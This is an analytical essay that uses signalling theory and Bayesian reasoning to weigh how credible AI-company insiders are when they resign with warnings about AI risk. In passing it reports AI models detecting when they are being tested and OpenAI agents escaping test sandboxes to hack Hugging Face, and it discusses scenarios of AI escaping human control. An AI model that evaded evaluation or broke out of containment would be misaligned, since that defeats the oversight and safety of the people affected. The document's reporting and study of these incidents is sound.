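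A signal is informative only if sending it is harder for one group than for the other. If education were equally hard for everyone, all the applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Forfeiting equity can meet this condition, even though shares worth $1 million are worth the same to a liar as to an honest person, because Spence counted psychological burdens as well as money. Staying is a burden for someone who thinks her work endangers the world, so leaving is a smaller sacrifice for her than for a liar.

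Let C be the value of what an insider gives up, and let F be what she gains personally from a public resignation, such as fame or a new career. Let S be what a clear conscience and a chance to prevent harm are worth to her if she is sincere. An insincere person gains only F by resigning, while a sincere one gains F + S. Only sincere people will resign if

F < C < F + S.

If C is $1 million, F is $300,000 and S is $900,000, a sincere insider resigns and an insincere one stays. If F rises to $1.1 million, both resign, so resigning no longer distinguishes them.

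Fame and a good new job therefore weaken the signal only to the extent that the insider could have expected them when she decided. The best-known earlier resignation posts had drawn a few million views, so Coxon had little reason to expect 169 million. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when few people outside the company knew it existed.

C can also be smaller than it looks. Another million dollars matters less to someone who already has ten million. Mills noted that other researchers had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, but presumably after their shares had vested. Coxon still had his OpenAI equity. An insider also gives up little by leaving if she expects the company's share price to collapse or if her manager was about to dismiss her.

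Someone who expects a catastrophe by 2030 also has little use for shares that she can't sell before then, so giving them up is a smaller sacrifice for her. This is true only of people who believe the warning, so it makes resigning a more reliable sign of belief.

After hiring people, the employer in Spence's model finds out how productive they are and can correct his opinion of how well education predicts productivity. But the public rarely finds out whether someone who resigned was sincere, so it can't learn from experience how far to trust such sacrifices.

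### From sacrifice to sincerity

Most sincere people don't resign and a few insincere ones might, so a sacrifice only changes the probability that someone is sincere. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 60% of insiders who warn the public about AI mean what they say, and that 30% of the sincere ones would give up equity to do it, compared with 2% of the insincere ones. Out of 1,000 such insiders, 600 are sincere, and 180 of those give up equity. Of the 400 who are insincere, eight do. So 180 of the 188 who give up equity, or 96%, are sincere.

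Dividing 30% by 2% gives a likelihood ratio of 15, which is how many times as probable an observation is if a claim is true as if it is false. The ratio depends heavily on the 2%. If the prospect of fame led 15% of insincere people to give up their equity, the ratio would fall to 2 and the probability of sincerity to 75%.

The sacrifice also matters less to anyone who already trusted the insider. On the original figures, a reader who was 95% sure that Coxon was sincere would become 99.7% sure.

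### From sincerity to truth

Sincere people have made large sacrifices for false beliefs. In 2011, Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning that Judgment Day would come on 21 May. Few people can have doubted his sincerity, but it was not evidence that the warning was true, because he got the idea from a radio preacher's reading of the Bible and would have believed it whether or not the world was about to end.

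A belief is evidence of danger only if people are more likely to hold it when the danger is real. Suppose that 5% of an AI company's staff would be deeply worried if the danger were high and 1% if it were low. An outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is high, then picks an employee at random and finds that she is deeply worried. The likelihood ratio is 5, so he should raise his estimate to 36%. If 4% of the staff would be deeply worried even when the danger was low, the ratio would be only 1.25, and he should raise his estimate to 12%. If her sacrifice proves only that her worry is genuine, it can't justify an estimate above 36% in the first case or 12% in the second.

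How far the percentages differ depends on where insiders' worries come from. Coxon told Mills that AI models can detect when people are testing them, and called this "just a daily fact" of the work. A researcher who became worried after seeing this might not have seen it if the systems were easier to control. But someone who joined the company to help after reading a frightening book at nineteen would be worried either way. Companies known for caution, such as Anthropic, also attract people who are already anxious, which raises the number of worried staff regardless of how dangerous AI is.

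### Why one resignation is weak evidence

The public hears from the employees who resign publicly, and they are not typical of employees as a group. The resulting distortion is called a selection effect.

Suppose the company has 3,000 employees, that 1% or 5% of them are deeply worried, as before, and that one in twenty of the worried resigns in public. Each employee then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of resigning publicly if the danger is low and a 1 in 400 chance if it is high. The chance of at least one public resignation is:

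- 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^3,000, or about 78%, if the danger is low;
- 1 − (1 − 1/400)^3,000, or about 99.9%, if the danger is high.

The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so someone who put the chance of high danger at 10% should raise it only to about 12.5%. A company of this size would probably have someone like her resign whether or not the danger was high, so the same worried woman would have been much better evidence if an outsider had picked her at random.

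The rarer public resignations are among worried staff, the more one of them shows:

| Share of worried staff who resign publicly | Chance of at least one if danger is low | If danger is high | Likelihood ratio | A 10% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 78% | 99.9% | 1.3 | 12.5% |
| 1 in 200 | 14% | 53% | 3.8 | 30% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1.5% | 7.2% | 4.9 | 35% |

A warning is somewhat more likely to be true if the person giving it had a lot to lose by speaking out. When employees risk that much, most of those who are worried keep quiet, so a company where few people are worried will probably have no public resignations. Other things being equal, Kokotajlo's resignation is therefore better evidence of danger than a similar one after OpenAI changed its exit terms.

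The number of people who could have resigned matters too. People who follow the news hear about resignations from across the industry, and in a group that large, a few people are likely to resign in alarm even if the danger is low.

### When several insiders agree

Several independent resignations would be far stronger evidence than one. In the company of 3,000, where one in twenty worried employees resigns publicly, the chance of at least eight public resignations is about 48% if the danger is high and about 1 in 6,000 if it is low. The likelihood ratio is roughly 2,800, enough to raise the estimated probability that the danger is high from 10% to more than 99%.

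The eight best-known departures since 2023 are far weaker evidence than that. They came from three companies over more than three years. If 15,000 people had worked there in that time, we would expect between seven and eight public resignations on average even with low danger, and the ratio for at least eight would drop to about 2. Also, not all eight people warned of catastrophe.

The calculation also assumes that each person decided alone. If eight friends agreed to leave together, their departures would be closer to one event, with a likelihood ratio of around 1.3 again. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discussed an extreme case, a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. For two people, X and Y, who both believe a claim H, he showed that the combined likelihood ratio is

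If two people, X and Y, both believe a warning, the strength of their beliefs as evidence for it is the product of two ratios. The first is the probability that X would believe the warning if it were true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if it were false. The second is the same ratio for Y, given that X believes the warning.

If Y blindly follows X, he is certain to agree with X whether H is true or false. Both probabilities in the second bracket are then 1, and his agreement adds no evidence. Goldman pointed out that this can also be true when Y doesn't always agree with X. If Y agrees 80% of the time but is no more likely to agree when X is right, his agreement still adds no evidence.

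People can also rely on the same method without having met. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagined that Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of others go by how the chickens strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think the two equally likely, because he could have predicted that everyone using the strut method would agree. Researchers who learned the same arguments about AI from the same books and online forums are in a similar position. Their agreement is good evidence that the arguments are persuasive, but much weaker evidence that the arguments are right.

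Most real groups are only partly dependent. Suppose two students, Beth and Chad, are each right five times out of six on true-or-false questions. Using Barnett's assumptions about how often Chad catches a mistake, the chance that their shared answer is right would be:

- 83% if Chad simply copies Beth, the same as for Beth alone;
- 91% if he copies her but has an even chance of catching any mistake;
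- 96% if he works it out separately.

In *When experts disagree* (2006), the philosopher David Coady objected to Goldman's argument, denying that dependent opinions are always worthless. One reason to agree is that a follower may have chosen his guru carefully, which would make his support some evidence that the guru is reliable. But if everyone already knew that he had chosen carefully, his later agreement gives them no further evidence.

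The insiders had many chances to influence one another. Sutskever and Leike led the same team, and Kokotajlo, Adler and Coxon all worked at OpenAI. Hinton's warning probably adds more, because he spent his career elsewhere and had long thought the danger was decades away, so his change of mind was hard to predict. Leike's complaint that his team lacked computing power is also fairly independent of the rest, because he could observe the shortage himself whatever he thought of superintelligence.

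### The employees who stay

Thousands of people at the same companies have not resigned, but for each of them, this is only weak evidence that they aren't deeply worried. In the invented company, 95% of the deeply worried staff don't resign publicly. Even if the danger is high, learning that a particular employee hasn't resigned publicly lowers the chance that she is deeply worried only from 5% to 4.8%.

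The behaviour of the whole workforce could be much more informative. If an outsider knew that one worried employee in twenty resigns publicly, and that exactly one of the 3,000 had done so, he should be reassured. High danger would lead to seven or eight such resignations on average, and exactly one is about 80 times as likely if the danger is low. But if only one worried employee in 200 resigns, exactly one resignation is nearly three times as likely if the danger is high. Nobody knows the real figure, so people can take exactly one resignation as a sign of either low or high danger.

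Worried employees have several reasons to keep quiet. They may be waiting for shares to vest, or they may fear that the company will punish them or that no other laboratory will hire them. Some may be more worried than the people who leave, but think they can do more good by staying. Coxon told Mills that there was perhaps sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" at Anthropic, which could help justify pushing ahead.

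Employees who stay at a company may also agree with a warning from someone who resigned. Evan Hubinger backed Coxon without leaving Anthropic, and he also said that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). His support makes Coxon's warning more credible if he would have contradicted a warning he thought was wrong, and as head of alignment science he has his own knowledge of the subject.

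Equity can change what people think as well as what they say. Goldman cited a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The researchers need not have lied, since interests can distort sincere opinions. Staff who own shares in an AI company might sincerely underestimate the danger in the same way. Goldman thought outsiders find it especially hard to detect a bias that a whole field shares, and gave the example of researchers who exaggerate their findings to attract funding. Safety researchers could have that bias as easily as anyone else.

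An anonymous survey would avoid many of these problems. If ten out of 200 randomly chosen employees said they were deeply worried, that result would be nearly 4,000 times as likely in a company where 5% of employees are deeply worried as in one where 1% are. Such a survey would be much better evidence of what insiders believe than any single resignation, but it would be evidence of danger only if their worries depend on how dangerous AI is.

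### Is trusting an insider a use of evidence?

Few philosophers would say that an insider's word is never evidence, but people assume it isn't when they say that resignations, and not evidence, drive public concern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a listener needs good reasons to think a speaker reliable. On their view, trusting an insider is an inference from evidence about her, like trusting a thermometer that has been right before. Non-reductionists hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have reason to doubt it.

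A third group thinks that a speaker gives the listener something like a personal guarantee, which justifies belief without being evidence. But a stranger who overhears the conversation seems to have just as good a reason to believe what was said, though nobody guaranteed her anything. This objection also applies when an insider stakes her fortune on a warning, although the guarantee view might seem to fit that case.

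A general right to believe what people say doesn't help when insiders contradict each other, since nobody can reasonably believe both sides. Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence that a non-expert can use to choose between experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree, their credentials and what others think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. Of these, a sacrifice is evidence only about interests and biases, and only about some of them, because someone with no financial motive can still have a distorted view. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, questioning whether non-experts who try to judge between experts reliably end up with better-justified opinions.

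The credibility of a warning depends on the speaker's access to the facts as well as their motive. In another of Goldman's examples, a man sits in a parked car with his eyes closed and listens to somebody describe the passing traffic. He has good reason to believe the description until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Ball's objection that Coxon showed no inside knowledge is also about access to the facts.

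That objection is reasonable for some of what insiders say. No one has seen a superintelligent machine, so employees who predict what one would do rely on arguments that outsiders can also examine. But an insider who reports how her company divides up its computers, or what a model did in a test, describes something she could see and most people could not. Believing her means relying on evidence, as believing a witness in court does, though she can be honest and still mistaken.

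Goldman thought that track records might be a non-expert's best guide. Only an expert can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. Coxon's statement that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 will be somewhat easier to judge after that date, though the word "could" makes it hard to prove him wrong. A prediction of human extinction can never build a track record, because nobody would be alive to confirm it. Insiders can build one only by making smaller claims that others can check.

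## What has been said for and against the insiders as witnesses?

Much of the argument in September 2026 was about the insiders themselves. Critics called their warnings advertising, or the work of a movement that had sent its members into AI companies. They also complained that Coxon was too junior, wanted a career in advocacy and offered no solution. Some of these objections, if correct, would make the warnings less likely to be true, while others would only make them less useful.

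### Warnings as advertising

A company that warns its product could overpower humanity is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. Huamani noted that sceptics have long regarded such warnings as a sales pitch, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, thought people could reasonably suspect AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and seeking regulation that suits them. He discloses at the start of the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

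The most serious of those suspicions is probably that insiders are shifting blame. When a company's AI agents break out of a test and hack another firm, the suspicion goes, its managers would rather discuss the mysteries of superintelligence than their own poor security. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made roughly this point in an interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said OpenAI's agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and that the sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) were "leaky and horribly designed".

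These suspicions are more plausible about the companies than about Coxon. He called both companies irresponsible and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, so he was probably not trying to promote either. LeCun doesn't believe the marketing theory himself, and calls talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Evan Hubinger's warnings also began before there was much to sell. Newton cites a 2022 talk in which Hubinger guessed that a model that believed it could kill people would do so. The chatbot Claude didn't exist then, and Anthropic was worth far less than the $965 billion it was worth by September 2026.

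Coxon denied that his post was a marketing stunt, and pointed out to Mills that his Anthropic equity had not vested. But if frightening warnings make AI companies look more valuable, his own could have made him money through his OpenAI shares. The size of his stake isn't public. If, for example, he owns $2 million of OpenAI shares and gave up $500,000 in pay and equity by resigning, his warning would have to raise OpenAI's value by 25% for him to break even. That would be a rise of $250 billion if the company is worth $1 trillion. If he owns $10 million of shares, a 5% rise would be enough.

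A warning like his seems more likely to lower OpenAI's value, which would add to his losses. So his answer was incomplete, but what he left out doesn't reveal much of a motive. He could settle the matter by giving the shares away or selling them when he can.

### A movement with members inside the companies

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, using evidence and careful reasoning. Many of them consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity's future. The movement overlaps with the rationalists, a community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong.

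Goertzel makes the most detailed case that Coxon belonged to the effective altruist world, and was already alarmed about AI, before he worked on advanced AI. In 2021, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022, he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from a foundation that finances much of the movement, though Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip". Goertzel adds that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, has for years advised bright young people to join AI companies and change them from within.

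If that is right, his alarm is weaker evidence of danger. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, argues that the rationalists' history of salvation stories and abusive experiments matters now that former members are asking for the public's trust. Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a summary accompanying the Chinese translation of Duncan's essay, describes a more practical worry, that the people who evaluate AI belong to the same circle of forty or fifty acquaintances as the people whose work they evaluate. The summary accepts that Coxon may be sincere, and calls for compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication and outside oversight, which would help whether the insiders are right or wrong.

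Politicians and executives were blunter. Senior figures in the Trump administration attacked effective altruism within a week of the resignation, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026), Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, compared the movement's "doomsayers" to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. Critics of the administration called the attack a distraction from growing public concern, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

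People who changed their minds are harder to explain this way. Hinton thought for decades that the danger was remote. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote a few hours before Coxon's post that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure. Clark's mild doubt may be more informative than a much stronger warning from someone who has expected disaster since university. By the same reasoning, support from Paul Christiano, a former government AI safety official who sees a meaningful risk, adds less, because he has worked on the problem in these circles for years.

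Other critics accuse the effective altruism movement of the opposite bias. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that it has grown too close to AI companies. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, says that Anthropic is "basically an EA organization" and that its IPO will bring the movement billions of dollars. If they are right, a loyal effective altruist had good reason to protect Anthropic in September 2026, but Coxon publicly embarrassed it.

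An insider's earlier beliefs also matter more for some statements than for others. Coxon's background is a reason to discount his sense of how likely a catastrophe is, but it has little bearing on his claim that AI models can tell when people are testing them, which he says he saw every day.

### Rank, time in post and access

Philip Ball emphasized Coxon's junior rank, and paddo notes that Coxon spent only a short time at Anthropic and did not work on alignment. These complaints combine a person's standing with what that person was in a position to know. A comparison of three insiders shows that the two don't always match.

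| | Hinton | Leike | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Senior researcher at Google and a pioneer of the field | Co-leader of OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable AI | Model-training researcher |
| Time in post | About ten years at Google | More than three years at OpenAI | Most of three years at OpenAI, at most four months at Anthropic |
| What he could observe | Google's research and the progress of neural networks over decades | His team's computing power and its standing in the company | How fast models were improving and what colleagues said in private |
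| Main warning | Machines may become cleverer than people and escape control | OpenAI put products ahead of safety | Companies are racing towards AI that improves itself |
| Does it depend on inside access? | Hardly | Almost entirely | Partly |

Hinton is the most eminent of the three, but his warning is a forecast, and eminent scientists can forecast badly. In 2016, he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ many radiologists. Leike is the best witness of the three, but only on a narrow subject.

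Coxon is a reasonable witness on how quickly models were improving, since that was his job, but a poor one on Anthropic's long-term conduct. He also wrote that AI executives try to sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately". He could know that without being senior, provided he heard them himself.

Senior colleagues then said similar things in public. According to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, Samuel Marks of Anthropic added that more senior employees were generally more worried. This is his impression, not a survey finding. But if Marks is right, critics who would rather hear from senior people would hear more alarm.

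### Grievances and later careers

Leike had lost an argument over computing power, and people who lose such arguments often judge the winners harshly. He also went to work for a competitor that presents itself as more careful, so his criticism of OpenAI may have helped his next employer. Both are reasons to look for evidence beyond his word. Coxon shows less sign of a grudge. He volunteered that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, which a vengeful employee would be unlikely to do.

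His plans are easier to criticise. His interest in work like Kokotajlo's leads Goertzel to conclude that his agenda is advocacy. Someone who earns a living by warning about AI can't easily announce that the danger has passed, because donors would lose interest and colleagues would feel betrayed. But employees of AI companies, who are paid much more, can't easily say that AI is dangerous.

Coxon has been accused of planning his publicity. Lambert notes that a long interview with Kokotajlo on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day as the thread, but considers Coxon genuine and thinks nobody involved expected the post to spread so far. Planning publicity isn't evidence of dishonesty, because honest campaigners want people to listen as much as dishonest ones do.

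Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. His fairest complaint is that Coxon presented himself as a programmer alarmed by the work and left out his earlier ties to the movement. A sentence about those ties in the thread would have let readers judge for themselves.

### Warnings without proof or a proposal

Two days after the resignation, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon's post was vague and would create more anxiety than change. She wrote that he had shared no emails, screenshots or specific examples and had suggested no legislation. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

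Coxon's lack of a detailed proposal has almost no bearing on whether his warning is true. A doctor can correctly diagnose an illness that she doesn't know how to treat. At most, a detailed proposal would show that Coxon had thought hard about the problem. Forlini also overstated the gap, because Coxon's sixth post did suggest a measure, though not in detail. It said that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

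The lack of proof matters more. Readers have good reason to give less weight to a claim of recklessness that comes without an example. But an employee who publishes internal emails may be breaking a confidentiality agreement, and the signatories of the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter asked for protection in that situation. Coxon's first posts mostly didn't describe specific incidents, though he could have done so without publishing documents.

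David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned at the start of October and explained why in The Atlantic. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, he wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer worked. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which rely on slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

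Robinson's essay is more useful to regulators than Coxon's thread, but it is no better as evidence that AI could cause human extinction. Robinson wrote mainly about a lack of care inside OpenAI.

### How companies and officials responded

Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. paddo stresses that nobody senior at either company said Coxon was wrong. Companies preparing to list on the stock market have legal reasons to say little, so their silence is only weak evidence that Coxon was right.

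Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September, the day before he told CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon. In it he raised two of the same concerns as Coxon, AI that improves itself and the OpenAI agents' attack on the company Hugging Face. But he rejected the ban, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

OpenAI had answered the departures of 2024 in a similar way. Sam Altman wrote that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do". He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then published a joint statement defending the company's safety work and admitting that nobody had a proven method for reaching artificial general intelligence. OpenAI broke up Leike's team and moved its members to other groups. Later that month, the board set up a safety committee, which Altman helped lead until September. When the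 *Right to Warn* letter appeared, a spokeswoman said OpenAI was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate. None of these replies addressed Leike's complaint that his team had lacked computing power.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed Coxon's warning as "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet" and suggested that the free market and conversations with industry could deal with any harms. Michael was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). Amodei had refused to let the military use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and in August a judge struck down the label as retaliation. By September, Michael's department had moved about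 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere.

More than twenty members of Congress called for action, according to Huxiu. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face and called OpenAI's handling of it "reckless". His investigation may be more useful than the statements of alarm, because its findings won't depend on anyone trusting Coxon.

Scientists have long disagreed about how worrying AI is. LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for the research behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio are deeply worried but LeCun is not, so deferring to the most distinguished scientists gives no clear answer.

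### The same test for people who reassure

Critics closely examined Coxon's shares, friends and career plans, but rarely examined the interests of people who said there was nothing to fear. LeCun complained that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". His new company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to the kind of AI that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and strict limits on AI research would presumably hurt him. Sankar's company sells AI software to the military. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence. These interests don't make any of them wrong, but anyone who counts Coxon's OpenAI shares against him should weigh theirs too.

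Critics also demanded more proof from people who warn about AI than from people who dismiss the danger. Coxon should have given examples, but LeCun should also support his claim of "zero concerns". He may be right that better sandboxes would have prevented the incidents of summer 2026, but that doesn't show that engineers will be able to contain much more capable systems. A claim of no risk needs at least as much evidence as an estimate of 10%. One good reason to ask more of people who warn is that a ban on improving AI would place a heavy burden on everyone else, including patients who might have benefited from new medicines, so whoever proposes one should have to justify it. That is a reason to demand more proof for the policy, not for claims about how dangerous AI is.

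People who believe the warnings can be just as selective. Some quote Amodei on the dangers of AI without asking whether the rules he favours would suit Anthropic better than its competitors.

### Four questions for any witness

Goldman's advice on choosing between experts suggests four questions to ask of everyone who speaks about AI risk:

- Could this person see what they describe, or are they making a prediction from arguments that anyone can examine?
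- What do they gain or lose if people believe them, counting shares, salary, lawsuits and reputation?
- Would they probably say the same thing if their friends and colleagues did not?
- What have they predicted before, and what happened?

Few insiders have published enough forecasts for anyone to answer the last question, but Kokotajlo has. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the future of AI. His colleagues credit it with anticipating models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports. He also underestimated some developments and overestimated others. He expected AI to match human experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but a system from Meta was playing at about that level in late 2022. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate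 ideological territories, which has not happened to nearly the extent he described.

Some of the forecasts that Kokotajlo and four co-authors made in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, can already be checked. They predicted that by the middle of that year AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and 65% on OSWorld, a test of using a computer. The best scores that summer were about 75% on SWE-bench Verified and below the forecast on OSWorld. Models passed 65% on OSWorld in November, but the best SWE-bench score at the end of the year was still only about 81%. In its own review, the team concluded that measurable progress in 2025 was roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted. By then, Kokotajlo had moved his central estimate for the most important milestones to around 2030. The scenario's most dramatic events are set in 2027, so nobody can check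 those yet.

Readers can compare forecasters who give probabilities by using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better, and underestimating a risk raises the score as much as overestimating it by the same amount. If seven out of ten predicted developments happen, someone who gave each a 70% chance scores 0.21, someone who gave each 50% scores 0.25, and someone who gave each 10% scores 0.57.

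People who reassure the public about AI also have track records. In January 2022, LeCun said on a podcast that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By spring 2023, OpenAI's chatbots were answering questions about this example correctly. LeCun could reply that a correct answer isn't the same as understanding, but he chose the example himself.

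Lambert concedes that many insiders have been "right again and again" about what AI would be able to do, and that they forecast it better than he did. He still doubts their next prediction, that AI will soon improve itself so fast that people lose control, because he thinks they underestimate the human and practical bottlenecks. Kokotajlo's record supports trusting him on roughly what AI will be able to do, allowing for his dates running early. But almost nothing in that record tests whether people can keep control of such systems.

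## Which of the insiders' claims have been checked, and what did the checks show?

Most of the insiders' claims that outsiders could check have proved accurate, or nearly so. Company documents confirmed OpenAI's secrecy terms, senior colleagues confirmed that some of Anthropic's staff fear human extinction, and the companies themselves reported that their models had entered other organisations' computers. Nobody can directly check the claim that drew the most attention, that AI could soon kill everyone.

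### What the companies did

The best-confirmed claim is that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff who refused to promise silence could lose their equity. Documents obtained by the journalist Kelsey Piper confirmed this, and Sam Altman admitted that the provision existed.

Leike's complaint about computing power has weaker support because it rests on people's accounts rather than documents. Four days after his posts, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had never given the superalignment team the promised 20% of its computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Kahn had about half a dozen sources who knew the team's work, but some of them may have been teammates with the same grievance. The promise was also vague. OpenAI had pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, so it could provide very little in the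 first year without formally breaking its word. It broke up the team before that year was over, and no published figures show how much the team received.

Coxon said very little about Anthropic's conduct that anyone could check. He had not seen the company compromise safety, but he feared that competition would lead it to. He told Mills that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

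An earlier decision by Anthropic fits that fear. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry. Coxon described the same reasoning among his colleagues seven months later.

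But competition hasn't prevented every pause. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August, and Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Two weeks is short, and Anthropic didn't say how long its delay lasted, so these cases don't show what either company would do if a pause threatened its lead.

### What colleagues believe

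Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger backed him, but his estimate of more than 10% covers the ten years to 2036, which extend past the end of the decade. He also called the risk from current models low. Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and Joe Benton also vouched for Coxon's account. Their support confirms that some senior staff take extinction seriously, but not that they expect it by 2030.

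OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is a more independent witness because he published his view two days before Coxon resigned. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, noted that Altman had also spoken publicly of a frightening new phase a few days earlier. Coxon had complained that executives sound calm in the press and admit their fear in private, but by the time he said so, some were admitting it in public.

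A few named colleagues can't show what thousands of employees think, but the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* gives a broader picture. Its signatories saw "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to pace AI development.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list with 1,134 signatories on 28 July, including Coxon, Hubinger and Leike. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) gives a total of 1,224 a day later. It also reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signatories at three companies with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn.

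| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

These shares are rough. Some of the 199 work elsewhere in Google, so the true figure for DeepMind is lower. Staff who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter or preferred not to get involved. Support was clearly much stronger among senior leaders, since the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

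The letter is also milder than Coxon's posts. It doesn't mention extinction, and its signatories ask for the means to slow down later rather than for a slowdown now. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers left out the worst dangers on purpose, so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of them. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they didn't want a pause. The signatories' published comments vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race", while his colleague Vie McCoy opposed stopping and looked forward to people living alongside many superintelligences.

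Signing also carried little risk for most employees. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. The letter is good evidence that more than a thousand employees worry about losing control of AI, but it can't show how many of them fear extinction.

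The worry had become more specific by November 24, when Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources described the debate. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

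Two dozen sources are much better than one, but worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones, and "many" could mean fifty people or five thousand. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* had reported that most people at these companies remained confident they could steer the technology without great harm to society. Neither article cites a survey of staff. Opinion may have shifted in the nine months between the articles, or a worried minority may have existed all along.

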